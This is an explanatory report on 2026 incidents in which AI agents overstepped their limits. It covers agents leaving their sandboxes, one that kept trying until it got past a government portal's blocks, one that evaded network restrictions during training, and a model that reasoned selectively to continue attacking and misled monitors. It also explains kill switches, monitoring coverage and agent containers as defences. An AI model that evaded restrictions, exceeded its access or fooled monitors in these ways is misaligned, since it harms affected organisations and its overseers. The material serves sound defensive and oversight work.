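Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the events to internet access that was "unintentionally made available". Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue and that it told the developers in late July. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection until Anthropic's own review found it, and that it notified Irregular on 27 July. The dates suggest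 that the other developers learned of the fault because of Anthropic's review.

Irregular has not published a total. It argues that cases arising from one evaluation scenario are "not materially separate incidents", however many outsiders they affected. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. His objection matters to anyone buying such services because each organisation that an agent entered has to change its own passwords and inform its own customers, even if the supplier has only one fault to repair.

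### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards entered the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicines, a task much closer to ordinary office research than the security tests were. The agent had internet access by design, and the portal was open to the public. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks and read files that were not public.

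The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, though the agent had created a small test file on the server. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent's visits to three other Australian sites turned out to be normal use.

The delay angered the government more. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the agency. OpenAI did not know what had happened for up to 55 of those days. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity, and OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency. OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according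 to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The warning then went to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday and that staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. They began to validate it on the Monday, confirmed the weakness on the Tuesday, and took the portal offline at six that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that the agency could manage the mailbox better, and said that the mailbox also receives hoaxes.

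OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect third parties on a slower track for public disclosure. Delaying publication makes sense while a weakness is still open, but the affected organisation needs to hear privately at once, even if the facts are incomplete, because it can take a portal offline without knowing every file an agent opened.

### How long detection and notification took

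The times below run from the unauthorised access, or from the earliest of several.

| Case | Cause as stated | Time to detection | Time to notification | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents overcame the intended isolation | Hugging Face: within 5 days; OpenAI: 8 days | 10 days | Hugging Face; account holders on other services |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Misconfigured test left internet access open | Up to about 3 months | Up to about 3 months; one organisation not yet reached on 30 July | Three organisations; other systems that ran the package |
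| Anthropic, fourth incident | Same | About 7 months | Later than that; no date given | At least one third party |
| Meta | Same | About 2 months | No date given | One company |
| Google | Same | About 2 months | No date given | Three companies |
| Services Australia | Agent took actions OpenAI did not intend | Up to 55 days | 84 days, plus 36 hours until staff saw the email | A government agency |

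For Meta and Google, detection means when Irregular told them. In the Anthropic and Services Australia cases, the developer discovered the breach after the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search old records. Without that incident, some of these organisations might never have been told of the breaches.

These delays matter for how long companies keep access logs. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and is warned of an intrusion on day 84, it can no longer check what the intruder did and has to rely on the developer's account. Services Australia could still review its logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Keeping logs for a year would have covered every case in the table with a known date.

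### What a company that hosts agents should check

In the Irregular tests, everyone involved believed that the network was closed, and the prompt described it as closed, but no control enforced this. OpenAI had tested its boundary, but it still failed. A company that hosts agents needs different measures for these two failures.

Before an agent starts, a small program can check for a missing boundary by trying, from the same environment, to contact an address that should be out of reach. If it succeeds, the platform should refuse to start the agent. Suppose the manufacturer tests a new version of its invoice agent against a simulated bank, but someone has left the real bank's address in the settings. The agent follows a prompt that describes the payments as simulated, and real money leaves the account. A connection test would have caught the mistake in seconds. The company should repeat the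 test after every change and run it on suppliers' environments too, since Anthropic had relied on a supplier.

Invented names should also be checked. In one Anthropic incident and in Google's test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. A made-up supplier in the manufacturer's test data could also share its name with a real company, which would then receive a stranger's payment queries. Test data should use the internet domains reserved for examples, which no company can own.

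A connection test doesn't reveal unknown weaknesses, so OpenAI's sandbox could pass one and still fail later. The company using the invoice agent therefore needs a second barrier that does not depend on the first. OpenAI now aims to prevent any single compromised component from giving an agent internet access. For the invoice agent, the payment credentials could work only from one machine, and the bank interface could enforce its €5,000 limit wherever a request comes from. The company should also list every service the agent may use and everything each service can reach. OpenAI's package service had the internet access that the agents lacked, although it looked like a minor convenience.

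Commercial products have protections that these tests lacked. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from its ChatGPT product. Anthropic reports that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it examined closely. Both developers produced these results themselves, after the incidents. A deployer that connects a model to its own harness may not get the same protection, so it should ask the provider which safeguards come with the model and which come only with the finished product.

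Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the internet the model had reached as simulated. An agent's account of its actions can mislead automatic monitors as well as human reviewers, so monitors also need facts that the agent did not write, such as the address it contacted.

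### What a company should do if other people's agents can reach its systems

A company can be affected without running any agents. Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in the table known to have noticed the intrusion on its own. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach by 30 July had not noticed, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email.

A company cannot pause someone else's agent, and at first it may not know whose agent it is. It can protect only its own systems. In the three incidents Anthropic first reported, Claude used basic techniques and no complex vulnerabilities, so ordinary security work would have removed much of the opportunity. The same is true of old systems that nobody has much reason to defend, such as the Medicare portal, which held statistics. The minister has since asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected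 government site.

The Medicare case also suggests that a long series of refused requests followed by a successful one should trigger an alert, even when the successful request looks valid. A human visitor who is refused a page usually gives up or asks for help, but an agent may keep trying variations. If the manufacturer runs a website where suppliers upload invoices, that site should have this alert. Automatic defences also help, but they may act late. The registry on which Claude published its harmful package took about an hour to remove it, and by then 15 systems had run it.

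The company also needs to be easy to warn. Services Australia checked its mailbox once a day and still took almost 36 hours to see the email, so the company needs a published security contact for urgent warnings that alerts someone on duty at any time. Staff need permission to take a minor system offline before they have confirmed a report. The manufacturer may also have to warn a supplier, because its invoice agent searches suppliers' websites for missing documents. It should decide beforehand who would write to the supplier, and count the deadline from the first credible sign of trouble rather than from the end of its investigation.

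### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News reports often call these agents "rogue". SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* uses the word for a model whose developer had instructed it to attack a target and wrongly told it that it was offline. The objection is that "rogue" blames the agent and takes attention away from the people who set the task, removed the safeguards and did not check the network. Constantin makes a similar argument about the word "escape". She sees the Irregular cases as a sandbox failure and a supplier management problem, since the models did what the exercise asked. Even a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account of the breach there told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

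Anthropic's own findings weaken the objection even for the Irregular cases, where it is strongest. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. It later withdrew much of that assessment. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned selectively in favour of continuing and had acted recklessly.

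Calling an incident a "misconfiguration" can also shift blame from the developer that trained the model to the supplier that set up the test. The same replays cast some doubt on Google's defence that its model acted appropriately by stopping. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped on its own, which Anthropic considered encouraging in July. But when researchers re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most runs. A single good outcome may be luck, and Google has reported three such outcomes.

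The operator is responsible under either description, because nobody can fine or dismiss an agent. An incident report is more useful if it records separately which boundary was missing or failed, who was in charge of it, and what the agent did once there were signs it had gone too far. Official guidance uses the plainer term "control incident" for a significant action that breaches an operator's limits or oversight and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. Investigators can apply this term without a theory of what the agent wanted.

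## OpenAI's delayed stop in September 2026 and its Control Room

In most of the summer's incidents, developers learned of a breach days or months after it began. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI monitor flagged a control incident within about 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. The training run still continued for about two and a half hours. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that stops a research job by cutting off its model output.

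### The delayed stop

OpenAI was training a model by reinforcement learning on information-search tasks. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report, the agent had to find information about a person who had published a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it bypassed the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot outside OpenAI. After the chatbot answered a test question, the agent sent 18 more.

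This did far less harm than breaking into Hugging Face, and the monitoring worked. CIOL, an Indian technology site, reports that the alert came about 12 minutes after the relevant request and that a human reviewer acknowledged it roughly three minutes later. But the run continued until someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. NDTV quotes the company as saying that the run's failure to stop led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The responders may have assumed that a serious alert would stop the run automatically, and therefore that nothing was seriously wrong if it was still going.

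A finance manager could make the same mistake. Suppose the manufacturer's platform is set to suspend the invoice agent automatically after a severe alert. She gets a message about three odd payments and sees that the agent is still working. Unless the message states whether the platform tried to suspend the agent, she can't tell whether the stop failed or the platform rated the alert as minor. If she acknowledges the message, that proves only that she has seen it. The message should state what the automatic controls did and name the person who must now decide.

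OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August was meant for cases where a responder is unsure whether to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covered likely violations of critical security boundaries in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the September alert fell under the rule, OpenAI stopped the run about two hours late. A rule of this kind works better as a timer in the software, because someone with that doubt will probably also be unsure whether the rule applies.

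OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also gave up training the model involved, although the training rewards had already penalised the behaviour correctly. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider, a Russian-language news site. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* puts the halt at 11 days, the time from the incident to the restart. OpenAI decided to pause its other work only after stopping the first run, so that work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

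One agent's behaviour halted so much work, presumably because other runs relied on the same kind of network restriction. If a deployer's invoice agent got past a connector that ten other agents also use, the deployer would similarly have to suspend all eleven or explain why the other ten are safe.

### What OpenAI's safety case left out

The September run had a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held. At least in OpenAI's summary, neither assumption covered what would happen after detection.

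On 29 September OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases, listed on its *Safety Systems* page as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case before training starts, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The reviewers all work for OpenAI and may want the model finished, but the individual vetoes would let a single reviewer with doubts stop a run.

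The guidelines also propose that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That would not have helped in September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert within minutes. The run should instead pause when the time limit expires unless a responder has recorded that the alert was false, and opening the alert should not reset the time limit.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceding that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. For those later stages, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review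 before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers.

A deployer's version could fit on one page. For the invoice agent, the claim might be that the agent cannot pay anyone outside the vendor list. The evidence would be a dated test in which the bank interface refused such a payment. The page should also include a response in case the claim proves false. If a payment to an unlisted payee appears, the platform suspends the agent at once, and the treasurer, who has authority to restart it, gets a call.

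### How Control Room stops a job

Inference means running a model to produce output, and an agent without it cannot choose a next step. Control Room uses this dependence. A job, in OpenAI's usage, can be a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and links the job to an approved safety case, which OpenAI requires for any research job in which a model acts as an agent.
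2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs model output, its code sends a request with the identifier to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
4. Before producing anything, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
5. To end the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination order, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
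6. When the job next requests output, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces nothing.

A job may use several models on several engines. They all check the same identifier, so one order cuts the job off from all of them. Without a shared identifier, a responder would have to find every model the job was using and might miss one.

Registration, required in the first step, shows only that someone approved an argument for the job's safety. The September run had such an argument, but it rested on a false premise. Responders can still use the link to find the assumptions behind a job, which could save time when an alert contradicts one of them.

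According to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI put the check at the inference layer because research jobs are decentralised and change often, while the engines share a small number of uniform code paths. If each team wrote its own stop function, a bug in one team's code could make its job impossible to stop, and nobody might notice until an emergency. Stopping jobs at the inference layer depends on every engine making the check, so OpenAI continuously searches, partly with agents, for unauthorised engines that might bypass or disable Control Room.

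Stopping takes up to 35 seconds because OpenAI's engines handle too many requests to check each one afresh, so they use a cache, a store of recent answers. If a job makes 100 requests a second and each approval is valid for 30 seconds, one check covers 3,000 requests. But if someone stops the job just after an approval, it can keep producing output until that approval expires. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

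Control Room also fails closed, meaning that an engine refuses a request if it cannot get an answer from Control Room, whether because of a fault or an attack. Otherwise, an agent or intruder could disable the stop by disabling Control Room. However, an outage of this one service can halt research across the company. At the announcement, this mode covered OpenAI's work on frontier models, and the company expected to extend it to its remaining research within days. The cache probably reduces the effect of short outages, since an engine with a recent approval may be able to continue for some seconds. If OpenAI removes that delay, even a brief fault could interrupt jobs, so Control Room would have to become more reliable.

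### Detection, decision and enforcement

OpenAI's 35 seconds cover only enforcement, the last of three stages between an unwanted action and a stop. Detection lasts until a monitor or a person raises the alarm, decision until a person or an authorized program orders a stop, and enforcement until the agent can no longer act.

An agent that takes one action every two seconds would take 4,500 actions in two and a half hours and about 17 in 35 seconds. The table applies this hypothetical pace to the September timings and to three faster responses to the same alert. The September agent actually asked the chatbot far fewer questions than this pace would imply.

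| Response to the alert | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in September | 12 minutes | About 2.5 hours, including enforcement | Included in decision | About 4,860 |
| Responder uses the full 30 minutes, then Control Room | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 1,280 |
| Responder orders a stop on acknowledging, then Control Room | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 35 seconds | About 470 |
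| Monitor orders the stop itself, then Control Room | 12 minutes | None | 35 seconds | About 380 |

Most of the improvement comes from deciding faster. Control Room makes this possible by giving the responder, or the monitor, an order that reliably takes effect. Once it is in place, cutting enforcement time from 35 seconds to zero would prevent only about 17 actions, while halving the detection time would prevent 180.

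Letting the monitor trigger the stop is fastest, and OpenAI allows this for some alerts, depending on their details and severity. However, false alarms can interrupt good work. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistaken. For many agents, a mistaken pause is reversible. If the invoice agent is paused for 20 minutes while someone checks an alert, a few suppliers are paid slightly later. A company can therefore let a monitor pause such an agent on fairly weak evidence and have a person decide whether to restart it.

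Counting actions also gives them all equal weight. A fast stop helps most when damage accumulates, as with a long series of wrong payments. It does little against a single irreversible action, which a limit must block beforehand.

### What Control Room does not stop

Control Room, which press reports call a kill switch, cuts off a job's access to model output, but the job's own code can keep running after the order. If the invoice agent has already started a program that sends 200 payment instructions, the program can send them without further inference. A responder also has to suspend the agent's credentials and cancel any payments waiting at the bank.

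Stopping an agent does not undo its actions, and it can leave work half done. For example, the agent may have released a payment but not yet entered it in the ledger. A clerk who sees the invoice still marked unpaid the next morning may pay it again. After any stop, someone should compare the agent's last recorded actions with the bank's records before anyone takes over its tasks.

Control Room also depends on a person or system noticing a problem first, and in July OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed that activity through its newer monitoring, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. If Control Room had been connected, the alert would have left ample time for a stop, but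 OpenAI has not shown that Control Room would have prevented the breach.

OpenAI's monitoring for future incidents works in stages. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to other AI models, which read the agent's reasoning and tool use and can review the whole transcript before alerting a person. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the inference it monitors, according to Help Net Security. The company now applies the monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations.

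Activity that the monitors don't cover can continue without triggering an alert. METR has estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. This range measures only coverage, not how much the monitors catch within the eligible traffic. A company should calculate the same percentage for its own agents, because even a good alarm on its finance agents won't detect a problem with a forgotten warehouse agent that isn't monitored.

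The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own. CIOL notes that the company has released no independent results for Control Room under different operating conditions, and no independent assessment showing that it can't be bypassed. The design is sound enough to copy, but a company that copies it should measure its own stopping time.

### What a company that buys inference can copy

Control Room does not cover OpenAI's customers. The company runs its products on separate, more centralised infrastructure, which Raj reports already has systems for taking down a model deployment. Taking down a deployment affects far more than stopping one job, so if the manufacturer's invoice agent goes wrong at night, the provider is unlikely to withdraw a model that thousands of other customers are using.

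The manufacturer can place a similar check one step before the provider's engines, which it does not control. All its agents would send their model requests through a gateway, a server that the manufacturer runs. Only the gateway holds the key to the provider's service. Each agent registers, receives an identifier and attaches it to every request, and the gateway refuses requests with an identifier marked as stopped. If the list of stopped agents is unavailable, the gateway refuses all requests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* mentions that Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have developed their own stop controls. A company may therefore not need to write the gateway itself.

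A deployer can improve on OpenAI's design in two ways, because it has far fewer requests to check and it controls the tools its agents use. An agent that handles 100 invoices a day, with 20 model requests for each, makes 2,000 requests a day, or one every 43 seconds around the clock. The gateway can check every request without a cache, so a stop takes effect at the next request. If the bank interface checks the same identifier before each payment, one order stops both the agent's next decision and any program it has left running.

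Like Control Room, the gateway can stop only what passes through it. An employee can bypass it, perhaps only to finish a task sooner, by connecting an agent through a personal account at the provider. The company can block direct connections to providers from its network and check expense claims for providers' names. A finished product such as Microsoft's Payables Agent is a harder case because its model requests go from Microsoft's software to Microsoft's cloud without passing through the customer's gateway. The customer therefore depends on Microsoft's off switch and on its own control over the mailbox and the ledger permissions.

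A customer that buys inference receives the model's output but cannot see the internal activity that OpenAI's classifiers inspect, and often sees little of the model's reasoning. Only the provider can withdraw a faulty model version for everyone, or notice that agents at several customers have begun to misbehave in the same way. A deployer should therefore settle in the contract whether and how quickly the provider will tell it when a monitor flags its agent, whether the provider can cut off one agent without cutting off the whole account, and whom the night shift can call and whether that person has authority to act.

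The company also has to prepare for its own gateway failing closed. If that happens on payday, the finance department needs a way to pay wages without any agent, and clerks who have used it recently enough to remember how it works.

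## Microsoft's controls for agents inside companies

Many companies will prefer to buy controls for agents with the rest of their office software rather than build their own. Microsoft already handles logins, laptops and email for many companies, so it can limit an agent at several points at once. By autumn 2026 it had described a fairly complete enterprise agent platform, although customers could not yet use all of it.

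### Agents as insider risks

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced new controls for agents. Hayete Gallot, who heads its security business, justified them by writing that frontier models, the most capable ones available, "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them. In an explanation quoted by The Indian Express, she said that developers train models to attain results, not around the norms of a particular organisation. Training for results often leads to reward hacking, she said, where a model scores well without doing what people wanted. She added that agents will collude with other agents to reach their objectives, even if no attacker has compromised them.

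Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compares capable AI models to insider risks, which are dangers from people who already have legitimate access, such as an employee who copies the customer list before resigning or sends a file to the wrong address. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* quotes his argument that any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. A company that accepts this argument limits and monitors an agent without having to decide whether the model is malicious.

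Much of this is older than the October announcement. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) already called for least privilege and for monitoring everything an agent does, and said that agents Microsoft cannot monitor may not operate in its environment.

The comparison with employees has limits. A clerk can process only so many invoices before a colleague notices something odd. An agent, unlike the clerk, has no salary or reputation to lose, a company can run fifty copies of it, and a new model version can suddenly change its normal behaviour. The technical controls therefore have to replace restraints that employers usually take for granted.

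The premise also helps Microsoft sell its controls, since a customer that distrusts every model needs them whichever model it buys. TVN24's *Microsoft zapowiada nadzór nad agentami AI. "Nie można ufać* quotes Nadella as writing that a model provider's assurances do not relieve companies of responsibility for what AI does on their behalf. This is sound advice for companies that deploy agents, but Microsoft also provides agents, including Payables Agent, and its customers' caution does not excuse faults in them.

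### Finding the agent and giving it an identity

Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer installs an agent on her Windows laptop and sets it up to match invoices with purchase orders. It works well and two colleagues copy it, but the IT department doesn't know it exists.

Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for registering, managing and observing agents. Its registry is supposed to list every agent in the company, with each one's owner and activity. ITPro's *Microsoft's new Agent 365 platform is a one-stop shop* reports that administrators can quarantine an unsanctioned agent so that it cannot connect to other agents or company resources.

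In June the registry supported more than 20 types of agent and agent connection on employees' own machines, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026). In October Microsoft said it was adding 35 types, for a total of 60, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A script the clerk wrote herself might match none of them. Microsoft says its security sensors will also find previously unknown agents, but a company shouldn't assume the registry is complete. Comparing it with network records and invoices from AI providers would reveal some of the agents it misses.

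Once Agent 365 has found the clerk's agent, someone has to oversee it. Microsoft's documentation calls this person a sponsor. The clerk's company ensures that the agent's access lasts no longer than necessary. The agent also gets its own identity through Entra Agent ID, part of the Microsoft service that manages logins and access rights.

Without a separate identity for the agent, the company could block it only by locking the clerk out too. But a separate identity achieves little if the agent can still use the clerk's saved browser login, so the company also has to keep the agent out of her part of the computer.

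### The execution container

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) limit what an agent's code can reach on the computer where it runs. A developer lists the permitted files, applications and network destinations in a settings file. The operating system enforces the list, and the agent cannot change its own permissions. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* gives the example of an agent that may edit a website's files but cannot open the user's personal documents.

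There are four types of container:

- A process container is the lightest. It runs the agent's code within the user's own environment but restricts its access to files and the network.
- A session container gives the agent a separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard.
- A Linux container lets an agent on Windows use Linux tools.
- A micro-VM, which is still experimental, gives the agent a small virtual machine of its own, separated by the processor's virtualisation hardware.

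The clerk's agent should run in a session container. There it cannot read her clipboard or type into her open windows, and it cannot use her browser login unless someone grants it access.

IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that process containers rely on isolation software that Windows, macOS and Linux already had. This is reassuring because, in Anthropic's experience, standard isolation software held up when a component Anthropic wrote itself failed. The newer part of MXC is the layer that translates one settings file into each system's own restrictions, so customers should test that layer most carefully.

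Writing the list of permissions can take several attempts, since an agent may stall if it can't access a file it needs. Clubic describes three modes that help. Enforcement mode blocks any action the list does not permit. Learning mode also blocks these actions and records each refusal. Permissive mode allows and records them, although other Windows protections still apply. These records exist only for process containers on Windows.

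Permissive mode can produce rules that allow too much. If a developer runs the agent this way for a week and then permits everything in the record, the rules would also allow access to, say, a payroll folder that the agent opened once by mistake. Someone who knows the task has to remove such entries. If nobody turns permissive mode off afterwards, the container keeps recording the agent's actions without limiting them.

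The container also does not restrict what an agent does at a permitted destination. The agents that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS sent commands to services they needed for their work. A container that allowed those connections would also have allowed the deletions. Preventing them would have required credentials that did not permit deletion.

Some agents do not run in a container. According to Clubic, the protection applies only if the application supports MXC and isolates the task. GitHub Copilot, Codex and Replit supported it in October, while Anthropic planned to add support to Claude Code. If the clerk had built her invoice agent on Claude Code, the company would have needed another way to isolate it in the meantime.

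One option is Windows 365 for Agents, which runs each agent on a cloud PC separate from any employee's machine. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), if someone compromises the agent, the damage stays within a disposable cloud computer. This applies only to what is on that computer, since an agent with access to a company's vendor database can damage the database wherever the agent runs.

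### Permissions for one task

Dynamic Permissions would apply least privilege to each approved task. According to Clubic, the agent would start with no standing permissions and could never receive more than its user has. Suppose the clerk asks her agent to match Tuesday's 80 invoices. The agent could read the invoice mailbox, the vendor list and the purchase orders, and write drafts in the ledger. It would lose this access once it finished the batch.

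A company could require a person to approve higher-impact actions, with cryptographic proof that the approval is genuine. This would address one failure from the Hugging Face incident, in which an agent acted on a "GO" from another agent.

The upper limit includes any errors in the user's own permissions. If an old mistake lets the clerk edit suppliers' bank details, the upper limit does not stop her agent from receiving the same right. The task limit should still exclude it, provided somebody has correctly worked out what matching invoices requires. A customer should ask Microsoft whether a fixed template or a model translates tasks into permissions. If a model does it, a persuasive description of the task might lead it to grant more access than the task needs.

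Shared agents can also defeat separation of duties. If the clerk who adds suppliers and the clerk who pays them use the same agent, it could add a supplier for the first clerk and pay that supplier for the second, without exceeding the rights of either. The company therefore needs a rule for the agent's own identity that forbids it from both adding and paying the same supplier. Microsoft plans to apply organisation-wide policies on top of the user's limit, and these could include such a rule.

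### Risk scores and restrictions

Prompt injection may compromise even an agent with the right permissions. Dynamic Agent Risk is meant to detect this. It would combine signals about the agent's identity, the data it handles, the device and network it uses, and its actions. It would also assess how much damage the agent could do and whether its behaviour is drifting from what the user or the company intended. The assessment updates as the agent works.

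A related control, Dynamic Conditional Access, would turn a rising score into restrictions. Depending on the company's policy, it could:

- block changes while still letting the agent read
- narrow the data or network destinations the agent can reach
- shorten or revoke temporary access
- require a person's approval
- isolate the agent's environment or stop the agent.

Help Net Security gives the example of an expense agent that encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The agent loses the right to approve expenses but can still review them. Similarly, if the manufacturer's invoice agent tried to open salary records, it could lose access to the payment tool but continue sorting incoming invoices.

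Partial restrictions disrupt work even less than a full pause, so a company can apply them on weaker evidence. But they have to cover every system that matters. For example, revoking the agent's access in Entra does not cancel a separate password it has for the bank.

Microsoft's products already do some of this. In an earlier announcement, Microsoft described risk signals from three of them that a security team could use to block an agent after a suspicious login or risky handling of data. Two of these sources, Defender and Purview, were still in public preview on 1 May.

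### What customers could use in autumn 2026

Microsoft's announcements mix finished products with plans. The table gives the latest status of each part as of October 2026.

| Control | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 | Generally available | 1 May 2026 |
| Discovery of agents on employees' machines | Preview; more types announced | May and 19 October 2026 |
| Entra Agent ID | In use with Agent 365; extension to newly discovered agents announced | 19 October 2026 |
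| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available | By 2 June 2026 |
| Process, session and Linux containers | Generally available | 7 October 2026 |
| Micro-VM containers | Experimental | October 2026 |
| Central control of containers through Intune and Entra | Due later | October 2026 |
| Project Perception | Public preview | 3 August 2026 |
| Dynamic Permissions, Dynamic Agent Risk, Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced | 19 October 2026 |
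| Guardian Agents | Announced | 19 October 2026 |

Press accounts differ on whether companies can already manage the containers through Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company devices. SC Media's *Microsoft announces new AI security features and Copilot+ PCs* describes the containers as generally available, with policies in Intune. Clubic and Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) both report that the Intune controls were still to come. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* had reported that a preview of the link with Agent 365 was expected in July, which may explain part of the disagreement.

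Until the Intune controls are available, the developer's settings determine what an agent in a container can reach. After that, IT administrators will be able to impose their own restrictions on process containers, regardless of what the developer allowed.

The sources also conflict on how strong the containers are. An earlier report in SC Media described the isolation as "hypervisor-backed", meaning that it is enforced by the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Microsoft's page from June attributes that kind of isolation only to micro-VMs, which were then a future feature. A company that relied on the SC Media report could believe it had hypervisor-backed isolation when its agents were running in ordinary process containers.

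In October, customers could register agents, give them identities and put some of them in containers, but they could not yet buy the controls that adjust an agent's access from minute to minute. This order is reasonable for most companies, because a risk score is of little use until a company knows which agents it has and can restrict them.

### Agents that supervise other agents

Microsoft first presented Project Perception in July as a defence against outside attackers. Its red agents look for weaknesses, its blue agents investigate threats, and its green agents fix problems. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* describes an orchestrator agent that assigns the work and a message bus that lets the agents share findings.

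In October Microsoft extended this system to a company's own agents. The new Guardian Agents examine the evidence on why an agent's risk has changed, and recommend or apply restrictions. They can also use what they learn to strengthen the company's policies. Security teams decide how much the Guardian Agents may do alone, and procedures called playbooks coordinate their work. The Indian Express reports that the Guardian Agents are supposed to supervise every action of every agent.

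The main argument for using AI here is the number of agents. Microsoft says it already operates among hundreds of thousands of them. If 200,000 agents each caused one false alarm a year, its staff would have to examine about 550 a day. Before Microsoft had such a product, Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents* similarly argued that there are not enough people to oversee everything AI does. It also warned that guardian agents work only as one layer among several.

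If no frontier model can be trusted, as Gallot assumes, a company cannot fully trust the model that supervises the others.

A supervising model may have the same faults as the agent it supervises, especially if both run on the same model or similarly trained ones. Suppose an invoice agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and its supervisor misses one harmful action in 20. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through in one task in 20,000. But if whatever misled the agent also misleads the supervisor in half the cases, the supervisor misses 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.05), or 52.5%, of harmful actions, and one gets through in about every 1,900 tasks. The supervisor would still be useful, but it would miss roughly ten times as many harmful actions as expected from its test results.

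To reveal this, the company has to test the guardian on cases that have already deceived the agent it supervises, rather than on ordinary mistakes.

Tampering can have a similar effect. A summary on Microsoft's security blog describes research in which a very small change to a model's internals gave it hidden harmful behaviour. If a company used the same altered model for the invoice agent and the guardian, both would have the hidden behaviour. In the same research, however, frontier agents could detect such changes, which is some evidence that AI supervision can find problems people would probably miss.

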